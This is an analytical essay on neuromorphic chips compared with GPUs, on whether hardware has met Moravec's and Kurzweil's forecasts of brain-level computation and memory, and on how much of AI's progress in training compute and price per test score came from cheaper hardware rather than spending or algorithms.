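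Low power doesn't guarantee low energy use, since a slow chip must run for longer. On the task of finding a few features that explain an image, TrueNorth used about as much power as Loihi but took over a million times as long. Davies and his co-authors knew of few, if any, published results in which TrueNorth beat the best conventional hardware of its time, despite the claim that Turchin relied on. SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS were also disappointing at the job they were built for. The survey cites a 2018 study by Knight and Nowotny in which GPUs simulated a densely connected model of the cortex faster and with less energy than neuromorphic hardware.

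More recent results show a similar pattern. In *All On-Board* (2026), Loihi 2 learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a simulated cart. It used over 1,000 times less energy than a laptop processor for the same training success. Much of the difference arose because the laptop processor drew 43 watts for a task that used only a small part of it. Training on an Nvidia GPU used about 1,000 times as much energy as on Loihi 2, but the researchers did not count this as a direct comparison because the GPU would have had to run the cart simulation too, with the same low-precision arithmetic.

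### Tests on language models

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe what they call the first modern language model on neuromorphic hardware. It has 370 million weights, very few by current standards. Each weight in its main layers has one of three values (−c, 0 or c), so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The model also summarises earlier text in a state of fixed size, which suits neurons that store their own state. Loihi 2 can send messages that carry whole numbers, so the model does not use all-or-nothing spikes.

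The researchers compared it with models on an H100 and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. Every chip served one user at a time. The figures are for texts of 4,000 tokens, and the score is the average across six language tests.

| Model and chip | Score | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, joules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, joules per token |
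|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued model, Loihi 2 | about 40 | 41.5 | 0.41 | 6,632 | 0.0037 |
| Same model, H100 | 39.6 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 30,600 | 0.0025 |
| Conventional model of the same size, H100 | 41.1 | 21.7 | 6.2 | 44,300 | 0.0054 |
| Llama-type model (400 million weights), Jetson | | 14.7 | 0.85 | 3,153 | 0.0068 |
| Qwen2 (500 million weights), Jetson | 51.1 | 14.1 | 0.91 | 2,639 | 0.0067 |

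Loihi 2 generated text three times as fast as an H100 running the same model and used 25 times less energy per token. But the H100 was a weak baseline because it ran far below the speed its memory allows. At 16 bits each, the model's weights take up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times per second, yet the H100 generated only 13.5 tokens per second. It most likely spent nearly all its time starting thousands of small steps, which better software could reduce.

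Operators of large GPUs also rarely serve one user at a time. If 25 people shared the H100 and neither its total power nor each user's speed changed, its energy per token would equal Loihi 2's. The reading test also favored the H100, because a model can process many tokens of a prompt at once. The H100 read nearly five times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a third less energy, although Loihi 2 used less energy on prompts of 500 tokens.

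The Jetson is a better match for Loihi 2, but it ran different models. These used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi 2's model used 8-bit weights, and one of them, Qwen2, was much more accurate. The researchers left out the Llama-type model's score because its developer had trained it on Italian. Loihi 2's figures are estimates from a preliminary version, partly based on running one block of the model on one chip. Abreu and colleagues expect further improvements, and the result is encouraging for small devices. But a twofold energy saving with a weaker model is far smaller than the thousandfold savings on the smallest tasks.

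### Why leading AI systems use other chips

Spiking networks are hard to train. The standard method calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. But a spike either happens or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. Researchers replace the abrupt step with a smooth curve during training, which introduces errors that build up in larger networks. They also have to track every time step, which takes much more time and memory. The largest deep-learning network in the 2021 survey to show a gain used 2,320 Loihi cores, the equivalent of about 18 chips. Training on the chips themselves was still mostly limited to adjusting a single layer.

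Developers therefore train on GPUs even when they plan to run the network on another chip, and they choose networks that GPUs handle well. These networks multiply large matrices in which most values are nonzero, which is the work Loihi helps with least. Kudithipudi and her co-authors mention the "hardware lottery", the idea that some methods win because suitable hardware happens to exist. A lack of suitable hardware may have held back spiking networks, but that doesn't show they would have won with better chips.

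Software also makes it harder to switch from GPUs to neuromorphic chips. GPU users can write a network in a few lines with PyTorch, a popular programming tool, and run it on many machines. Programs for neuromorphic chips often work on only one chip design and require knowledge of its details. The field also lacks widely accepted tests, and Kudithipudi's group concedes that most users won't switch until they see a clear advantage.

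Memory costs may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Davies and colleagues estimate that the densest memory manufacturers can build into a processor costs about 100 times more per bit than DRAM. Loihi needs the more expensive memory because its weights must sit beside its circuits. This arrangement saves energy on a small network but makes a large one unaffordable, whereas a conventional computer can keep a large model in DRAM. For this reason, Davies and colleagues expected the first commercial uses in sensors and robots, and they hoped that new memory technologies would eventually lower the cost. Memristors are among the candidates, but they vary from one device to the next and are difficult to combine with ordinary circuits.

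Investment has also been small. The Nature review cites a forecast that the market for neuromorphic chips would reach $557 million in 2026, less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in its financial year to January 2024. The review suggests that the lack of a mathematical proof of advantage may have put investors off, since neuromorphic researchers can point only to the example of the brain. Quantum computing has such a proof for an important problem, factoring large numbers, and has attracted billions of dollars.

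Intel's researchers reply that Loihi came from a small research programme and competed with products that large companies had refined for decades. They regard its results as a lower bound on what the design can do, and conventional deep learning as only one possible use. Their argument is reasonable for control, search and sensing, where the chip did well, but less persuasive for large AI models, because better engineering won't by itself make on-chip memory as cheap as DRAM.

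Kudithipudi and colleagues hope neuromorphic computing will have an "AlexNet moment". AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 convinced many researchers that deep learning worked, needed only two GPUs. A neuromorphic breakthrough could also start with a small machine. But AlexNet ran on GPUs that anyone could buy, and it won a contest whose results the field already trusted. To achieve something similar, neuromorphic researchers, several of whom work for companies that make the chips, would have to agree on such a contest and win it.

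## Has cheap hardware reached the estimates for a human brain?

Cheap hardware has reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but not his estimate of its memory. In 2022, $1,000 in 1998 money bought a graphics card that could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second, within the period Moravec had predicted. His machine also needed 100 terabytes of working memory, which cost about $157,000 in early 2025 and several times as much by late 2026. Kurzweil's speed targets were at least a hundred times higher than Moravec's. For the targets whose dates have passed, $1,000 machines were about 10 to more than 500 times too slow, depending on the target and the number format.

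The scores depend on which year's dollars are used. The comparisons below adjust each target price with the US consumer price index, so $1,000 in 1998 becomes about $1,900 in 2024. They use manufacturers' peak speeds and the price of the graphics card without the rest of the computer, both of which favour the forecasters.

### Moravec's speed target

The best GPU of 2022 in Epoch AI's data was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Ponce (2026), in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, puts it at over 50 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar, in 2024 dollars. That makes 5 × 10¹³ for $1,000, half of Moravec's target. But he was writing in 1998 dollars, and with those

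50 × 10⁹ × 1,925 = 9.6 × 10¹³ operations per second,

which is close enough. If one converts his instructions to FLOP/s as Grace does, the target is only 3 × 10¹³, and the card beats it without any adjustment for inflation.

Moravec's date held up even though price-performance has doubled only every two to two and a half years since 2010, because most of the gain came before then. A personal computer did about 100 MIPS in 1997. By 2008, Nvidia's GTX 280 offered roughly 500 million operations per second per dollar. That meant $1,000 bought about 5,000 times as much computing power as in 1997, a doubling every 11 months. The next hundredfold gain took more than 14 years. Part of the early jump came from switching to GPUs, which reach such speeds only on highly parallel work. Moravec would probably have accepted those speeds, since he credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS for chess although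 its general-purpose power was only a thousand MIPS.

Graphics cards have hardly improved in computation per dollar since 2023. The $270 AMD card of that year gave 79 billion 32-bit operations per second per dollar. HotHardware's *Best GPU Options To Buy As NVIDIA RTX 50 Prices Surge 41%* (2026) recommended AMD's RX 9070 XT at $730, which AMD rates at 48.7 trillion operations per second, or 67 billion per dollar. Nvidia's RTX 5090, at about 105 trillion, gave 52 billion per dollar at its launch price of $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* reports that by 2026 the cheapest one in the United States cost $5,000, which lowers the figure to 21 billion per dollar. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that card prices rose 35% in three months.

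The main cause of the price rise is the memory shortage, since every card needs fast DRAM that AI data centres also use. Hardware still meets Moravec's speed target despite the price rise, because $1,000 in 1998 money buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With 8-bit numbers, the RX 9070 XT does 389 trillion operations per second, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in today's money.

### Kurzweil's speed targets

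Kurzweil's 1999 book gives more than one price for its 2019 forecast. The MetaFilter thread cites $1,000, while Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes a passage that gives $4,000, both in 1999 dollars. That passage equates a brain with 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second.

Four thousand dollars in 1999 was worth about $6,100 in 2019, enough to buy fifteen of the RX 5700 XT cards that AMD launched that year at $399. Each card did 9.75 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so fifteen would have done 1.5 × 10¹⁴, less than a hundredth of the target. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti listed at $999 and did 215 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The same budget would have bought six, which would have done 1.3 × 10¹⁵, about a fifteenth of the target. With the $1,000 version of the forecast, each shortfall is four times as large. Future and Cosmos found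 a shortfall of about a thousandfold, but it compared the forecast with an expensive Apple desktop.

Kurzweil's 2005 target was half as high, 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 by around 2020, and hardware missed that too. Nvidia's RTX 3080 cost $699 in 2020. At that price, Kurzweil's $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second at 32 bits and 4.5 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits. His date without shortcuts was 2025, when hardware still fell short by a factor of nine at 8 bits.

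Kurzweil's forecasts for supercomputers were much more accurate than his forecasts for $1,000 computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Governments could make up for slow improvement in processors by buying more of them, which a buyer with $1,000 could not do.

### The price of a brain's memory

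The table gives the approximate cost of Moravec's 100 terabytes in each year, not adjusted for inflation. The flash price for 2020 is interpolated between IBM's figures for 2016 and 2025.

| 100 terabytes of | 2020 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $300,000 | $157,000 (April) | $800,000–$940,000 |
| Flash | $16,000 | $7,000 | perhaps $30,000 |
| Disk | $2,700 | $1,500 | more than $1,500 |

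The prices for late 2026 are rough estimates. Tom's Hardware reports that RAM prices rose by 500% in 12 months and that solid-state drive prices rose nearly as much. The DRAM range is based on an assumed five- or sixfold rise from the low of April 2025, and the flash figure on a fourfold rise.

By 2025, 100 terabytes of disk storage cost less than $1,000 in 1998 money. But disks are too slow for his machine, which needs DRAM. DRAM was about 80 times too expensive in April 2025 and at least 400 times too expensive by late 2026.

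Kurzweil's 1.25 terabytes costs an eightieth of the amounts in the table. That much disk storage was within his $1,000 budget by 2008 at the latest, and that much flash by 2012. But he based his forecast on a roadmap for RAM, and in 2018, the year he predicted, that much DRAM cost between $6,000 and $9,000, five to seven times his budget after adjusting for inflation. By April 2025 it cost just under $2,000, or about $1,200 in the dollars of his book. The price was therefore close to his target seven years late, before the price surge moved it further away.

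### The end of one megabyte per MIPS

Moravec's rule that computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS is far off for the chips that met his speed target. The first three rows below are his examples. The other rows count one floating-point operation as one instruction.

| Machine | Operations per second | Memory | Megabytes per million operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium computers, 1980 | 10⁶ | 1 megabyte | 1 |
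| Supercomputers, 1990 | 10⁹ | 1 gigabyte | 1 |
| Largest supercomputers, late 1990s | 10¹² | 1 terabyte | 1 |
| Fugaku supercomputer, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5,000 terabytes | 0.01 |
| Nvidia H100, 2022, 32-bit | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 80 gigabytes | 0.001 |
| Nvidia H100, 2022, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 80 gigabytes | 0.00008 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, 2025, 32-bit | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 32 gigabytes | 0.0003 |

The RTX 5090 almost exactly matches Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed. By his rule for matching memory to speed, it should have 105 terabytes of memory, but it has only 1/3,300 of that. Holding 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s and cost about $37 million.

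Moravec noted that audio and video processors are exceptions to the usual ratio of speed to memory, with many MIPS for each megabyte. GPUs began as video processors. In his account, buyers set the ratio. Since 2010 they have chosen more speed relative to memory, because the price of arithmetic has fallen much faster than the price of memory.

The ratio slightly exaggerates the change, because an H100 can't read its memory as fast as it can calculate. It takes 0.024 seconds to read all 80 gigabytes. Moravec's rule implies reading all of memory once per second, and at that rate an H100's memory connections could support about 3.4 terabytes. Thirty H100s could therefore read 100 terabytes in a second if they had enough memory to hold it.

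### The scores

"Short by" is the target divided by the performance of the hardware that $1,000 (or the stated sum), adjusted for inflation, could buy. Supercomputer speeds are for calculations with 64-bit numbers.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ operations per second, largest supercomputers | About 2008 | Met, with ten times as much in 2008 |
| Moravec: 10¹¹ operations per second on one chip | About 2008 | Met by GPUs |
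| Moravec: tens of billions of bits on one memory chip | About 2008 | DRAM reached 16 billion by 2019 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ operations per second, $1,000 | 2020s | Met in 2022 at 32 bits |
| Moravec: 100 terabytes in the same machine | 2020s | DRAM at least 400 times too expensive in late 2026 |
| Moravec (2009): 10¹⁴ operations per second, home computer | 2029–2039 | Met early, if a graphics card counts |
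| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶, supercomputer | 2010 | Met in 2012 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶, $4,000 | 2019 | Short by 130 at 32 bits, 15 at 8 bits |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶, $1,000 | About 2023 | Short by 150 at 32 bits, 28 at 8 bits |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶, $1,000 | About 2020 | Short by 180 at 32 bits, 22 at 8 bits |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶, $1,000, without shortcuts | 2025 | Short by 75 at 32 bits, 9 at 8 bits |
| Kurzweil: 10¹³ bits of working memory, $1,000 | About 2018 | DRAM 5 to 7 times too expensive |
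| Kurzweil: 10¹⁷, $1,000 | Early 2030s | Not yet due; in 2026 short by 900 at 32 bits, 110 at 8 bits |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10¹⁸, $1 million | 2019 or 2042 | First date missed by 34 at 32 bits; in 2026 short by 10 |

The 8-bit column is fairer to Kurzweil, since he assumed the simple calculations of a neural network. Even there, hardware falls short of his forecast by a factor of ten or more at nearly every date. A tenfold gain takes about eight years at a 2.5-year doubling time, which isn't a terrible error for a forecast made in 2005. Moravec's forecast looks better mainly because it required less computing power.

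### How much computation does a brain need?

The most thorough recent estimate of the brain's computation is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of the brain's parts. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and a model needs perhaps 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He found this range plausible because several experts did and because he thought the arguments for lower figures were stronger than those for higher ones.

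He trusted Moravec's method less. Nobody knows exactly how many FLOP/s it would take to replace the retina, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also imply higher totals. He took estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main range wasn't far too low.

The Landauer limit sets a rough upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. If a FLOP corresponds to at least one erasure, the brain can't perform more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive.

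Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ both fall within his range. An H100, which costs about $30,000, reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

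### How much does a synapse store?

Moravec's one byte per synapse was a guess, but later measurements came surprisingly close to it. Bartol and colleagues (2015) reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, from electron microscope images. They looked for pairs of synapses that connect the same two cells on the same branch. Such a pair has had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The differences were small enough for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and

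log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits.

In 2024 Samavat and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Bartol's, revised this to between 4.1 and 4.6 bits with a different statistical method.

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses hold 59 terabytes, a bit more than half of Moravec's figure. Kurzweil's detailed count allowed 10,000 bits per connection, about 2,000 times the measured value. However, the 4.7 bits describe only a synapse's strength. A computer must also record which neurons the synapse connects, and identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits. A full list of connections with their strengths would therefore take about 500 terabytes, unless the wiring is regular enough for a program to regenerate it. According to Carlsmith, the synaptic weights in Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so the program regenerated the anatomy at every time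 step.

The measurements also come from one small region of rat brain, and a synapse's size may not reflect everything it stores. But they make it unlikely that Moravec's memory target was far too high, so the shortage of memory in cheap hardware remains a problem for his forecast.

### The brain's lead in energy

If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it manages

10¹⁵ / 20 = 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

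Nvidia's B200 of 2024, at 0.44 picojoules per 16-bit operation, manages 2.3 × 10¹², or 22 times fewer. With a gain of 40% a year, chips would catch up after

ln 22 / ln 1.4 = 9.2 years,

in about 2033. At the slower rate of 26% a year, it would take until about 2037. For a whole data centre that runs H100s at a typical share of their peak speed, the gap is about 220-fold, or 16 years of progress from 2022 at the faster rate.

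These dates are at least as uncertain as the estimates of the brain's computation. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, the B200 is already more than four times as energy-efficient as a brain. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain does 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, which is 17 times the most that Ho and colleagues, in their central estimate, think chips of the present type could ever achieve at 16 bits.

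### How far the date moves

Kurzweil thought that errors in estimating the brain's computing capacity hardly mattered. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he wrote that a thousandfold error would cause a delay of nine years. With a doubling time of 2.5 years, the delay would be 25 years.

An error of a hundredfold moves the date by

2.5 × log₂ 100 = 16.6 years.

Starting from 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000 at the end of 2022, at 32 bits and in 2024 dollars, the same doubling time gives these dates:

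| Requirement | $1,000 buys it in about |
|---|---|
| 10¹² FLOP/s (Moravec, 1974) | 2009 |
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's middle) | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2042 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 2050 |
| 10²¹ (Carlsmith's unlikely extreme) | 2083 |

The dates at which hardware reaches the estimates in Carlsmith's plausible range alone span 33 years. The later dates are probably too early if card prices stay as high as in 2026, although 8-bit arithmetic would make them several years earlier. The date depends as much on the buyer's budget as on the estimate for the brain. A buyer with $1 million, the highest price that Grace thought a developer would wait for, can afford the hardware 25 years before a buyer with $1,000.

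### Do the numbers compare like with like?

Critics can object that a brain doesn't perform FLOPs. It has no central clock, stores memories where it processes signals, and may use chemistry that a count of spikes would miss. A single number also can't show how much the comparison between brains and computers varies by task. Moravec himself estimated that a person does general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, a speed that machines passed in the 1940s.

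*The Singularity Is Near* argues that AI needs only the brain's useful function. Kurzweil's example is an implant that regulates insulin as a pancreas does, without simulating every pancreatic cell. He thought his higher figure of 10¹⁹ calculations per second might be needed only to copy a particular person. Similarly, Carlsmith's estimates don't assume that the brain works like a computer, only that some program with that many FLOP/s could do the same tasks.

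The reply is sound, but it weakens the forecasts. If AI can use different methods from the brain, it may need far less computation, so an estimate of the brain's computation can't give the earliest date for machine intelligence, nor can it give the latest, since the software may not exist when the hardware does. The estimate can only support the claim that hardware of a certain size would be enough for someone who knew what to run on it.

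In 2015 Grace calculated that renting as much computation as Moravec estimated for a human brain already cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun, but it hadn't. She argued that once people are sure hardware has passed the human level without a major change, they can rule out that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

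That inference needs qualifying, because her $3 covers only running a mind. A developer must first train it, which can take far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but its training used about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much. Moravec had allowed for a factory computer only a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own.

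## How much of AI's progress came from better hardware?

Cheaper hardware explains about a fifth to a quarter of the growth in training compute, the number of operations that developers use to train their largest AI models. Most of the rest came from spending more, and some came from training for longer. When better algorithms are also counted as a source of progress, hardware's share of the total drops to about a seventh. Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts of when machine intelligence would arrive on the price of hardware, but cheaper hardware has been one of the smaller causes of progress.

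### Splitting the growth of training compute

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

compute = (FLOP/s per dollar) × (dollars of hardware) × (seconds of training) × (share of peak speed achieved).

When factors multiply, their logarithms add. A factor's share of the growth is therefore the logarithm of its yearly growth divided by the logarithm of the total. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times, the share of cheaper hardware is

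ln 1.4 / ln 4.5 = 0.336 / 1.504 = 22%.

The other factors together must then grow 4.5 / 1.4 = 3.2 times a year.

Current data support both rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI considers even its best records accurate only to within a factor of three, but such errors hardly affect the trend because compute has grown by about ten orders of magnitude since 2010. Most recent studies of AI chips find that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year. The table gives hardware's share for different pairs of rates.

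| Price-performance, growth per year | Compute grows 4× a year | 4.5× a year | 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 19% | 17% | 16% |
| 1.4× | 24% | 22% | 21% |
| 1.5× | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| 2× (Kurzweil's curve) | 50% | 46% | 43% |

Even if hardware had improved as fast as Kurzweil expected, it would explain no more than half of the growth.

In 2010, a language model from Johns Hopkins University took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to train. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, nine billion times as many. Over those 15 years, hardware became about 150 times cheaper, improving by a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 60 million must have come from more spending, longer training and better use of the chips.

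This calculation slightly understates hardware's share. The rate of 1.4 compares GPUs with other GPUs, but most developers in 2010 still trained on CPUs. One rough estimate puts the gain from switching to GPUs at a factor of 50, which would raise hardware's share of the growth between those two models from 22% to 39%. Shorter number formats also helped, by a factor of eight over ten years according to Epoch AI, or 1.23 times a year. If price-performance at a fixed number format grows 1.35 times a year, adding the shorter formats raises hardware's share of the growth since 2010 from 20% to about a third. But there is little left to gain from either change.

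### More chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 by chip speed (up 1.41 times a year), number of chips (1.69 times) and length of training (1.53 times). On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 27% of the growth, more chips for 41% and longer training for 33%. A faster chip may also cost more, so the 27% is not the share due to cheaper hardware.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends in speed and cost to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speed grew 2.5 times a year, and hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year. A dollar therefore bought 2.5 / 1.9 = 1.3 times as much speed each year. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement accounts for 30% of the growth in speed, and higher spending accounts for the other 70%. On the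 same scale, half the growth came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. The costs are mostly estimates, which the team expects to be within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases, and the data cover only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Still, the result agrees well with the studies of individual chips.

Training cost provides another check, because it counts hardware only for the time a run uses it and so reflects both the size of the machine and the length of the run. The growth of this cost multiplied by the growth of price-performance should give the growth of compute. Epoch AI's latest estimates are that cost grows 3.5 times a year and price-performance 1.49 times, which gives 5.2, close to the measured 5. An older estimate, from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), is that cost has grown 2.4 times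 a year since 2016. Multiplying that by 1.35 for hardware and 1.23 for shorter number formats gives 4.0, at the low end of the measured range.

Longer training will probably stop contributing soon. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, but a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that these together improve by a factor of eᵍ a year, and that a run of T years must end on a fixed date with whatever was available at its start. Its result is then proportional to

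T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g.

If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, their combined growth rate is g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the present trend, the largest runs will reach this limit in about 2027. Developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, which weakens the argument for waiting to start one but doesn't remove it.

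### Where the money went

Buyers spent $3.8 billion on the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales data in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Spending rose 16-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Cheaper hardware thus accounts for a quarter of the growth in computing power sold, the same share as for training. The share varies a lot from year to year. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, spending rose 56% and performance per dollar rose about 80%, so better chips account for more than half of that year's growth.

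In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had slowed from roughly 6 times a year in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, cheaper hardware accounts for 44% of growth at the 2.5-fold rate.

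The largest training runs have grown about twice as fast as new capacity, which can't continue for long without using up most of the world's AI chips. The whole industry would have to build faster to keep that pace, and according to an essay from Epoch AI, AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon expected their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, to grow by more than three quarters in 2026. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's tally of company reports.

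| Companies | Period | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Full year | $410 billion | $720–740 billion (expected) |
| The same four | Third quarter | $113 billion | $207–210 billion |
| The same four and Oracle | Latest quarter | $105.8 billion | $230.4 billion |

The quarterly figures come from Fitzgerald, from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which also relays Financial Times reporting, and from PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). PYMNTS includes one more company but reports a lower total for 2025, probably because it leaves out leased equipment. None of these sums went entirely to AI, and some of the increase bought no extra computing. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory prices.

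Whether the spending can keep growing is uncertain. The five companies in PYMNTS's count spent $31.8 billion more in the quarter than their operations brought in, and about half of the fund managers in a November survey expected at least one of the large AI builders to announce a spending cut within six months. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from the case of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If spending and training time stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years instead of less than a year and a half.

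A breakdown in logarithms divides up the progress that occurred, but it doesn't show what would have happened if hardware had not improved. At 2010 prices, Grok 4 would have cost at least 150 times as much, and nobody would have trained it. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for larger machines, these produce more capable models, and the models attract users and more investment. Cheaper chips helped start that cycle, so they were probably responsible for some of the progress that the breakdown attributes to spending.

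### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is measured by how much less compute is needed to reach a given result. The early standard estimate came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or 1.7 times less each year. For language models, Epoch AI uses a rate of 3 times less each year, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 6.

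Some estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at how much compute later models needed to match the test scores of earlier ones. That compute fell by a factor of 60 per year when the author weighted capability levels by judgement, and by a factor of 16 when he took the median. He expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. These figures measure how fast others catch up with a result that someone has already achieved. Followers can train on the leading model's answers, which cuts their compute but doesn't help anyone go beyond the leader, so algorithmic progress at the frontier is probably much slower.

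At a rate of 3, hardware's share of the combined growth in compute and algorithms is

ln 1.49 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 0.40 / 2.71 = 15%,

compared with 41% for algorithms. At a rate of 1.7, hardware's share is 19%, and at 20 it is 9%.

The calculation treats algorithms and compute as independent, but they are not entirely independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text strictly in order. It measures how much compute each needs to reach a given loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The gain from switching to transformers therefore grew with the amount of compute a developer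 used. Other improvements, such as a better way of adjusting the weights during training, gave about the same gain at every scale.

Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar conclusion by studying past discoveries. They report in Epoch AI's newsletter that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. So part of what the estimates count as algorithmic progress depended on large machines. This only partly supports the case for cheap hardware, since large budgets were the main reason those machines were large.

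### The price of a test score

Algorithms and hardware also make finished models cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the tokens that each model used on a test by the lowest price on the market at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They then fitted the equation

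log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), and β₂ measures how the price changes while the score stays the same. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year.

To isolate algorithms, Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices include little profit that further competition could remove. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they found that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year, the same as the usual estimate for training. If hardware contributed a factor of 1.4 a year, it accounts for only 15% to 21% of the fall in the price of reaching a given score. These figures are averages, and on GPQA-Diamond the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest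 scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

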